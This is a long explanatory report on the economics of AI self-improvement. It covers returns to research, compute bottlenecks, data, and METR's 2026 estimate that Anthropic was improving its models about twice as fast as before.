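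Checking seems just as important for AI. In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, Zhuang (2025) set up groups of small language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models solved mathematics problems, checked each other's answers and stored the ones that passed in a shared memory. Zhuang then trained the models on those answers.

The groups scored 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points higher on average than the original models, which brought them closer to the scores of models with more than 70 billion parameters. Zhuang removed parts of the system and found that checking by other models was the main cause of accumulation. The further training sustained it from round to round.

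Mathematics is a favourable case because answers are fairly easy to check, whereas many research ideas need an expensive experiment to test. A higher score than the original model's also doesn't show that the loop gain is above one, because the improvements could still shrink from round to round.

*TerraLingua* (2026) placed AI agents in a simulated world where they could create and reuse lasting artifacts. Some societies built on earlier creations, wrote down norms and formed institutions, while others collapsed or stopped accumulating. Accumulation depended on a combination of pressure from the environment, limits on what agents could remember or process, and shared artifacts. Scale, intelligence and creativity weren't enough alone, so adding more or smarter agents won't necessarily start it.

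In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents invented new languages and passed some of them on to newcomers. Only sufficiently strong models could develop a language, but weaker ones could learn it. The same may be true of research methods, in which case a company could use its best model to find a method and many cheaper ones to apply it. The experiment shows invention and transmission, which cumulative culture needs, but not a long series of improvements that build on each other.

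## Whether research gains outpace rising difficulty

An AI laboratory keeps what it has learned, but its progress slows as new ideas get harder to find. People who expect a sharp threshold and people who expect gradual progress disagree about how much improvement extra research produces as this happens. Researchers estimate this quantity, called the return to research, by comparing how fast AI software improves with how fast research effort grows.

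### Dividing one growth rate by another

The return to research is Eth and Davidson's r, the number of software doublings for each doubling of research effort, and equals λ/β in the Jones equation. In that equation, the percentage growth rate of efficiency is proportional to L^λ divided by A^β. If the growth rate has been roughly constant, L^λ and A^β must have grown equally fast, which gives

r = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

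For example, the efficiency of training image-recognition models doubled about every 9 months between 2012 and 2022, while the number of researchers publishing on the subject doubled about every 13 months. Dividing 13 by 9 gives an r of about 1.4.

This method is useful because it works on data from human researchers, years before AI does all the research. But r equals loop gain only under full automation. Until then, loop gain also depends on how much improvements in AI add to a research effort that still includes people.

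### Harder ideas don't rule out acceleration

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence on rising difficulty. They measured research productivity, meaning the growth rate in a field divided by the number of researchers, and found it falling in every case they examined. The paper's 2017 version gives declines of about 5% a year for seed yields and 6.8% a year for computer chips. Across the US economy, research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s while research productivity fell 41-fold.

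Falling research productivity is compatible with an intelligence explosion. Productivity falls whenever β is above zero, but a fully automated loop fades only if β is larger than λ. Chips are the most famous case of ideas getting harder to find, yet their returns to research are very high. With λ at one, their β of about 0.2 gives an r of about 5. Chip density doubled roughly every two years, so it rose about a million-fold in forty years, while the research needed for each doubling rose only about 18-fold. For the US economy, with the same λ, a β of about 3 gives an r of only about 0.3.

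The economy-wide estimate of r is less reliable than it looks. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reanalysed the data and found that research effort and economic productivity had risen almost in step, which makes the 66 years of data equivalent to only about three for separating λ from β. They also couldn't reject the possibility that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, had no effect on productivity. Someone who already believes that research drives growth can still use the estimate of r, but the data give little independent support for that belief.

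### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for five kinds of software. In the table, reinforcement learning means training by trial and error, and SAT solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once.

| Software | Ratio of growth rates | Best estimate of r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image recognition | 1.45 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
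| Reinforcement learning | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Chess | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |

Four of the five estimates are above one, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below one. For each of the first four, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for how fast efficiency had grown, which they combined with broad starting assumptions about λ and β.

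Chess is the exception, with 255 measurements of the program Stockfish, but the simple ratio fails there. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year while the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23%, a ratio of 2.4. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the Jones equation to the full record, they estimated r at about 0.8. At that value, 23% more testing each year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. Stockfish was improving much faster than that, probably because it still had easy gains left. AI research is also young and growing fast, so the same error could affect the estimates for AI.

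Eth and Davidson start from these figures and add a rough estimate for algorithms in general. A typical algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%, which gives an r of about 4. They say to take this estimate with "an especially large grain of salt".

They then adjust r upwards. Training efficiency leaves out gains from later stages, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it tools, which could double r. It also leaves out much of the progress in what AI can do at all, which could double r again. Their best guess is an r of about 1 to 4, "though with high uncertainty". Their range for a world with a fixed number of chips is lower, at 0.5 to 2, because growth in computing power may have produced some of the past progress.

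The upward adjustments are questionable. Counting the gains from fine-tuning and tools raises the growth rate of the output, but people also worked to produce those gains. If that workforce grew faster than the rest of the field, which seems likely for newer methods, the growth rate of the inputs should rise too, so r would not fully double.

Later estimates are mostly closer to one. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

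Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 is meant to reflect the efficiency of running AI models, which determines how many AI researchers a fixed number of chips can support. Because data on running efficiency are sparse, Tadepalli pools one estimate of it with three estimates of training efficiency. The central estimate combines efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year with staff growth of about 2.4-fold. If research inputs had instead grown threefold a year, it would be 0.84.

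Throughout the literature, results depend on one or two growth rates in this way. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion never happens in the fifth of cases where efficiency grows slowest, but happens in 85% of the fifth where it grows fastest. Knowing that growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

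All these estimates matter only to the extent that AI labour can make up for a shortage of experimental compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure that extent at four AI companies.

### Loop gain while people still do much of the work

The estimates of r describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate loop gain for the present mixture of people and AI. They multiply three numbers:

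- **The return to research is about 1.** Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year.
- **The response of research effort to capability is uncertain.** It measures how much more research a company gets done when its AI improves.
- **The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5.** This comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Using 1% more computing power in training adds about 0.065 points, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1% more efficiency does the same.

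The product exceeds one if the middle number is more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so the loop is self-amplifying if each additional ECI point adds more than about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues use *uplift*, the factor by which AI tools raise the output of a person or team, to see how far the real number is from this bar. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, studies had not clearly shown any uplift in engineering. Anthropic's engineers have since reported an uplift of about fourfold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the fourfold rise works out to about 9% per point.

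This puts the loop gain at about 0.56. If a company permanently increases its research effort by 1%, its algorithms eventually become 1% more efficient than they would have been, which adds 0.065 ECI points. Each point raises research effort by 9%, so the better AI adds about 0.56%. The next round adds 0.32%. Each round adds less than the last, so the total increase approaches 2.3%, more than double the original 1%.

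In a note about the paper, METR researchers who helped write it call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the link from capability to research the most uncertain part, and they don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### One different estimate reverses the verdict

Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency, one of which is tenfold. Tenfold growth is about 3.3 doublings, compared with about 1.6 for threefold growth, so using the higher figure raises the return to research from 1 to about 2.1. If nothing else changes, an ECI point then needs to add only about 7% to research effort, and loop gain rises from 0.56 to about 1.2.

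The next table applies this arithmetic to other estimates in the paper. The uplift of 1.4 to 2 comes from a METR survey of technical workers. The loop gains are calculated from the paper's inputs, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report them as findings.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Research effort each ECI point must add | Loop gain if uplift is 1.4-fold | If uplift is twofold | If uplift is fourfold |
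| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5-fold | 18% | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 15% | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 13% | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 7% | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

The 3.5-fold and tenfold estimates both cover all stages of training, so differences in what they count don't fully explain the gap. The estimates fall on opposite sides of the critical point, even though the researchers were trying to measure the same thing.

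The tenfold estimate isn't conclusive either, because loop gain depends just as much on the growth of research inputs. If inputs had grown about 3.7-fold a year instead of threefold, loop gain would be back at one even with tenfold efficiency growth. Inputs may well be growing that fast now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this out because nobody outside the companies knows what share of research spending goes to AI labour. Their threefold figures for efficiency and inputs also come mostly from before the spread of coding agents, so updating only the efficiency figure could make loop gain look too high.

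The figure of 6.5 could be too high or too low, because better algorithms may not be equivalent to more computing power. One study finds that efficiency in the first stage of training grew 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones, so better algorithms may help mainly at large scale.

### What self-reported uplift is worth

The fourfold uplift comes from an opinion survey of engineers at one company, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. With threefold efficiency growth, an overestimate hardly matters, because uplift would have to be about 12-fold to bring loop gain to one. With tenfold growth, an uplift of 3.2-fold would be enough, so even a modest overestimate could mean that the true loop gain is below one.

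The comparison also takes the starting uplift from studies, one of which found that AI made engineers less productive, but the later uplift from engineers' own estimates. If the engineers would already have reported a 1.5-fold uplift in early 2025, the reported increase would be only 2.7-fold, and loop gain would fall from 0.56 to 0.40. The engineers were also describing Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points came from a different model.

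A more basic problem is that research effort includes experimental compute as well as engineers' output. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If companies divide their money efficiently, 1% more labour adds about a third of a percent to research effort. By this reasoning, making every researcher four times as productive raises research effort only about 1.6-fold. Loop gain would be about 0.19 if efficiency grows threefold and 0.39 if it grows tenfold.

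Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate how much research effort responds to capability without using surveys. Older research implies that making an AI one ECI point better is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of it. Multiplying this figure by AI labour's share of research spending gives the estimate. With threefold efficiency growth, AI labour would have to account for at least half of all research spending for loop gain to reach one. With tenfold growth, it would have to account for between about a quarter and a half.

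Companies don't publish this share, and Cunningham and colleagues assume it is still low. The method also relies on old data and on the assumption that companies spend their money where it helps most. Still, its result points in the same direction as the corrections to the survey. In the table, the loop gain is above one only when the highest estimates of efficiency growth and uplift are combined. The loop was probably still below the critical point in the period these data cover.

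That conclusion leaves out one way AI helps research. The three-part formula covers AI becoming more capable, but better software can also reduce the computing power AI needs, so the same chips can run more AI researchers. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues model this as a second loop that adds to the first. A strong enough second loop could make AI progress self-amplifying even if the first is too weak on its own.

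### Whether the response is rising

The figure of 9% a point is an average over more than a year, so loop gain could have crossed the threshold recently even if its average is still below it. Suppose the first ten of the 16 points raised research effort by half and the last six produced the rest of the fourfold increase. Effort would have risen by about 4% a point at first and 18% a point later. Loop gain would be about 1.06 over the last six points, but still average 0.56 over the whole period.

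The response has almost certainly risen over the longer run. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when the models were barely useful. A company that devotes 100 times as large a share of its research computing power to coding models as it used to presumably finds their work more valuable. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

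It is less clear that the response will keep rising. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' improvements cost more at first, about $2,500 for each 1% speedup, but their returns fell much more slowly.

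This suggests that agents can quickly use up the easy improvements in a problem, after which more AI labour adds little. But the evidence is limited, because the agents' curve comes from a single run on one small problem. More capable models may also find improvements that the tested agents couldn't.

### Narrow capabilities and broad ones

The ECI measures capability as a single number, but the feedback loop depends only on the skills that improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities and distinguish them from the broad ones that raise economic output. They think AI progress is more likely to become self-amplifying in narrow capabilities first, especially where a computer can check the results, as in software, games and mathematics. For example, an AI can try thousands of ways to make a program run faster and time each one, but it can't check a business strategy or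 a new scientific theory so easily.

Progress in algorithmic efficiency could speed up while progress in broad capabilities slows down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each 1% rise in efficiency raises the pace of further improvements by 1.2%, which is enough for a self-amplifying loop, but that the effect of efficiency on broad capabilities weakens by 0.3% with each such rise. The net figure for broad capabilities is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below 1, so their growth rate falls while efficiency accelerates. This could happen if broad skills depend on kinds of data that better algorithms can't replace.

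Narrow progress can also stall within AI research, because some parts of building a model are much easier to check than others. Testing whether a change makes a finished model run faster takes fairly little compute, but testing a new model design may require a large training run.

If training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only the second, then making the second ten times as efficient reduces the total computing power needed by a factor of 1.8. Making it 100 times as efficient raises that factor to 1.98, and further improvement can't raise it above two. Progress would be rapid at first and then stop unless AI learned to improve the first process too. Some parts of training also have little room for improvement. For example, if a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed.

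A loop gain above one in narrow research tasks would therefore be weaker evidence of an intelligence explosion than the same gain across AI research as a whole. Chan and colleagues add that society would have more time to respond if AI became superhuman in a few fields long before it became superhuman in general.

Narrow progress could quickly become broad, though. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI that is good only at optimising algorithms might discover one that learns from far fewer examples or keeps learning while in use.

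## Whether computing power and data hold the loop back

AI researchers need chips for experiments and data for training models, and adding researchers doesn't automatically add more of either. People who expect a sharp threshold think that enough good researchers could make do with the chips a company already has, while people who expect gradual progress think the supply of chips would soon limit the pace of progress, however high the returns to research are.

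### Whether researchers can make up for missing chips

Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity between researchers and experimental compute is above one, more researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below one, the shortage limits research however many researchers there are.

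A standard formula for research output is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

where K is experimental compute, L is research labour and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose that both inputs start at 1 with equal weight, and that automation then multiplies labour while compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 10,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
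| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | none |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

In every row, 1% more labour adds 0.5% to output at the start. After labour has grown 100-fold, another 1% adds 0.91% if the elasticity is 2, 0.5% if it is 1, and only 0.01% if it is 0.5. Under full automation, loop gain is the return to research, r, multiplied by this figure. If r is 1.5, loop gain starts at 0.75. It rises to about 1.4 if the elasticity is 2, stays at 0.75 if it is 1, and falls almost to zero if it is 0.5. Whitfill and Wu show that with an elasticity below one, better software alone can cause an explosion only if ideas get easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible.

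Even the middle case could keep the loop below the critical point. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending at leading AI companies, which leaves labour with a weight of one-third. With that weight, their central estimates of r, which Chan and colleagues cite as between 1.2 and 1.9, give a loop gain of only 0.4 to 0.6.

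### Two opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to infer the elasticity from what companies buy. When computing gets cheaper relative to researchers, companies buy more of it per researcher, and the size of the shift shows how easily one replaces the other. They collected figures on staff, wages, chip prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 yearly observations.

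The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute was 2.58 when compute was measured as raw computing power, which suggests that the two are good substitutes. The estimate fell to −0.10 when compute was measured by how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

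The answers differ because computing got cheaper while experiments got more expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the price of a calculation falls tenfold while the largest training runs grow 100-fold. An experiment a tenth the size of the largest run then costs ten times as much as before. Over this period, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If they need calculations, they were switching to an input that was getting cheaper, which suggests that one input can easily replace another. If they need large experiments, they were spending more on something even as its price rose, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

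Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on experimental compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one news report about OpenAI. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed a lot. The first estimate falls below the critical value, to 0.89, when they calculate the price of compute differently, although they describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar.

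The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether useful experiments have to get bigger as the largest models do. Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion driven by software alone is probably impossible if experiments have to grow this way, but that nobody has enough data to tell whether they do.

### Algorithms that help mainly at large scale

Small experiments can hide the value of an improvement, which is one reason to run large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They changed one component at a time in a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, and measured how much more computation training needed. Individually, most improvements made training less than twice as efficient.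 All the tested changes together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM, made it only 7.9 times as efficient.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes and found that the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach one level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimate that the switch to Transformers reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352, and that a better balance between model size and data reduced it by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold efficiency gain that they can account for.

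Efficiency gains that depend on growing compute stop when compute stops growing. In a made-up example, a new design starts out twice as efficient as the old one, and its lead doubles with each tenfold increase in training compute. After a millionfold increase, it is 128 times as efficient. Someone measuring algorithmic efficiency would see years of steady progress, although researchers made only one discovery and the later gains came from larger training runs.

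Estimates of r could then be much too high for a world with a fixed number of chips. For example, Cunningham and colleagues' figure of about 1 would fall to 0.37 if they used the slower efficiency growth found for small models.

A shortage of compute could also prevent discoveries. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithms that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and validate. Gundlach and colleagues add that some algorithms might make small models worse but large ones better, so a researcher who could run only small tests would reject them.

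The evidence for this comes from very small models, with at most 29 million parameters. The results for 2023 rely on extrapolating the LSTM's performance to about 100,000 times as much compute, and are sensitive to how steeply that performance improves with scale.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large scale, but suggest this may be because companies were scaling up. A company with a fixed number of chips would have more reason to look for algorithms that make good use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do. If it found none, progress would reach a ceiling. In their extreme example, capability is training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. With compute at 10, raising algorithmic quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but further improvements don't raise capability until the company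 gets more chips.

### Getting more out of each experiment

The case for a software explosion despite limited chips depends on making better use of experiments. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that if better algorithms halve the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. But this doesn't increase the number of experiments near the size of the largest training run, because that run benefits from the same algorithms. The argument works only if researchers can still learn what they need from experiments on models that fall further and further behind the best ones.

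Small experiments might be able to replace large ones, because developers already train several small models, fit a curve to the results and predict how a large one will perform. The work of Gundlach and colleagues partly supports this. They compared tiny models of several sizes, which let them detect that the Transformer's lead grows with model size. If an experiment a thousandth the size of the largest run is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many with the same computing power. However, Whitfill and Wu show that a one-time gain like this doesn't change the condition for an intelligence explosion. To change it, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small models to large ones.

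AI could also choose experiments better, design them more carefully and stop unpromising ones early. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, argues that the benefit depends on whether good ideas follow a pattern. Suppose one of 1,000 possible designs works. Without a pattern, even a brilliant researcher must test about 500 on average. If a pattern lets the researcher rule out 90% of the designs in advance, the average falls to about 50.

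Davidson also doubts that economists' estimates for other industries apply to AI. Those estimates would limit the speed-up from unlimited research labour to between about twofold and 100-fold. They come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, and they describe having more workers, not smarter ones. AI researchers can also run smaller experiments, an option with no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

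The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer experiments of that size than it could ten years ago. Progress hasn't slowed, which suggests that having fewer large experiments may not hold the loop back. But the number of researchers also grew, and leading companies may have increased their own computing power for experiments as fast as their training runs.

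Davidson thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which would mean that a shortage of compute matters mainly in the later stages of an explosion. This estimate rests on a judgment, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that a low ceiling on the speed-up is implausible. In the table above, lowering the elasticity from 1 to 0.83 reduces the speed-up from 10-fold to 6-fold when labour grows 100-fold, and from 100-fold to 15-fold when labour grows 10,000-fold. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance of a very large explosion, equivalent to at least a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year on existing hardware.

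### Growth spurts

Some research needs much less compute than the rest, so AI may speed up one part of model-building while another part barely changes. In Cunningham and colleagues' example of two training processes, only the second of which AI can improve, the computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes.

The first process can end a self-amplifying period very quickly. Suppose that loop gain would be 2.4 if AI could improve all of training, and that the two processes start out equally expensive. A 1% improvement in the second process then raises overall efficiency by only 0.5%, so loop gain starts at 1.2. Once the second process is 40% more efficient, loop gain has fallen to 1, although overall efficiency has risen by only 17%.

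Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, give another reason to expect spurts. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, but an AI agent can reach only the lower ones, which it picks quickly and cheaply. The share of apples left on the tree is

q·e^(−hH − gG) + (1 − q)·e^(−hH)

where q is the share within the agent's reach, H and G are the amounts spent on people and agents, and h and g are the rates at which each finds apples.

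Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast per dollar as people do, with g at 1 and h at 0.1 per thousand dollars. After $3,000, the agent alone would have picked 38% of the apples, and people alone would have picked 26%. After $10,000, the agent would have reached its limit of 40%, and people would have picked 63%. The best plan is to pay for the agent first and then switch to people.

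In this model, a new agent causes a one-time jump, after which people improve the system at the same percentage rate as before, whereas in the standard models a better agent speeds up research permanently. Cunningham and Shetty expect the jumps to blur into a fairly smooth trend, because companies release new models often and human discoveries create new work for agents.

The early evidence fits this model. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported that an agent had tried about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut training time by roughly 11%. In a public contest to train such a model as fast as possible, two improvements found with AI saved about 1.2% and 0.9%, while Muon, a training method that people invented, saved 21%. More capable agents should be able to find improvements that are harder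 to reach.

In Cunningham and Shetty's model of self-improvement, each improvement an agent finds makes the next agent more capable. The process sustains itself without people only if there are enough improvements just beyond the agent's current ability. A shortage of these could therefore stop it, even if there are plenty of harder improvements to find. They think pretraining may have such a shortage, because testing a change there is slow and expensive.

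### How much of the progress comes from better data

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) suggests that better data could explain most of this progress, drawing on an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Companies used to train models on largely unfiltered web pages. They now filter this text heavily, create synthetic data aimed at particular skills and spend billions of dollars on data.

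Synthetic data can save a lot of computation. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one, BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. But someone had to train BERT first. Savings like this help companies catch up with the best existing model, though they are weaker evidence that a company could surpass its own best model without more compute.

How much data contributes is uncertain. In a comparison that Gundlach and colleagues cite, most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency, but the creators of one newer dataset reported a tenfold gain. Epoch AI notes that some studies tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

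If better data did cause much of the progress, its effect on the feedback loop depends on whether AI can keep supplying it. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress past 2028. People may also struggle to provide useful examples for AI systems that outperform them. In mathematics and coding, models can instead generate solutions and learn from the ones that pass a check. Many tasks in AI research can be checked this way, but a biologist may have to wait months for the result of an experiment. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to slow AI's progress in other fields than to stop AI from improving its own software.

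Cunningham and colleagues think that better filtering of web text is a one-time gain and that AI could help more with later stages of training, for example by designing tasks for models to practise on.

### When better AI pays for more chips

So far the number of chips has been fixed, but better AI also earns money and attracts investment, which companies can spend on chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues apply the theory of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues to this wider loop. Progress accelerates without outside help if the following contributions add up to more than one:

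- better AI finding better algorithms
- extra income paying for training compute and data
- extra income paying for experiments and for running AI researchers

If these are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 (invented numbers), the total is 1.1, which is enough to sustain the loop even though software improvements alone would fade. Spending on training compute and data could even be enough by itself, without better algorithms. Requiring the total to exceed 1 is a weaker condition than the one for a software explosion, because it lets chips and money grow as AI improves. The growing income can also relieve a shortage of compute for experiments by paying for more chips.

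The wider loop is slower, because companies have to build chip factories, power plants and data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The loop is also hard to measure, because AI companies' budgets depend on what investors expect as well as on what AI can do. The companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors provide most of the money they spend. Spending can't keep multiplying for long. If it started at $100 billion a year and tripled annually, it would reach $24 trillion after five years, a large share of the world economy. An acceleration through this loop would therefore probably be gradual, unless AI also made the economy grow much faster.

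### Experiments that could decide the matter

The most direct test would vary labour and compute separately. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they improve the software. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary research labour, and they suggest using AI labour to reduce the cost. Companies could instead ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both, which would be cheaper still.

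The survey could show how much each input matters now, but probably not how easily one replaces the other. By the formula above, with equal starting weights, doubling labour raises output by 46% if the elasticity is 2, by 41% if it is 1 and by 33% if it is 0.5. Managers can't guess precisely enough to distinguish these cases. With 100 times the labour, output would rise 30-fold, 10-fold and twofold respectively, and even a rough experiment could tell those apart. Only AI labour could be increased that much, and the company would have to keep the chips running the AI researchers separate from those running the experiments.

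Ho and Whitfill also want to test whether algorithms developed in small training runs still work in large ones, and how much of the progress comes from data. Gundlach and colleagues ran scaling tests, but only on small models. METR's NanoGPT test varied spending on agents, which included both AI labour and the chips for experiments, so it can't separate the two. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still wanted AI companies to provide data from randomised experiments on labour and compute. Testing whether small-scale improvements carry over to the largest models would take about as much compute as training one of those models, so only a few companies could do it.

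## What measurements inside AI companies show so far

In 2026, METR got unusually good access to one AI company's internal data and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. It is much less clear whether the pace will keep rising. Nobody has published the experiments that would show how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

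METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) puts the team at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used for data analysis. The data covered unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR didn't ask to try those models itself.

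METR published its findings on 5 November. Most of the team thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses, such as those that make different assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

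The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make the later rise look bigger. Its models now do so well on many of the benchmarks that little room is left to measure improvement.

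Including Anthropic's recent unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. The unreleased models make that harder to believe.

A few extra models can matter this much because a one-off jump and a faster pace look alike at first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an index normally rises by one point a month. After six months, a six-point jump followed by the normal pace gives a gain of 12 points, and so does a doubled pace. After a year, the jump gives a gain of 18 points and the doubled pace gives 24.

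### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, as estimated, it would be only about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. The 80% is a very uncertain judgment, and Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on it. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation.

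The interview evidence is mixed. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. AI was mostly helping people do research and couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

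People outside Anthropic can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, other key measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing this material might not settle the matter, because much of it has several plausible interpretations, according to METR.

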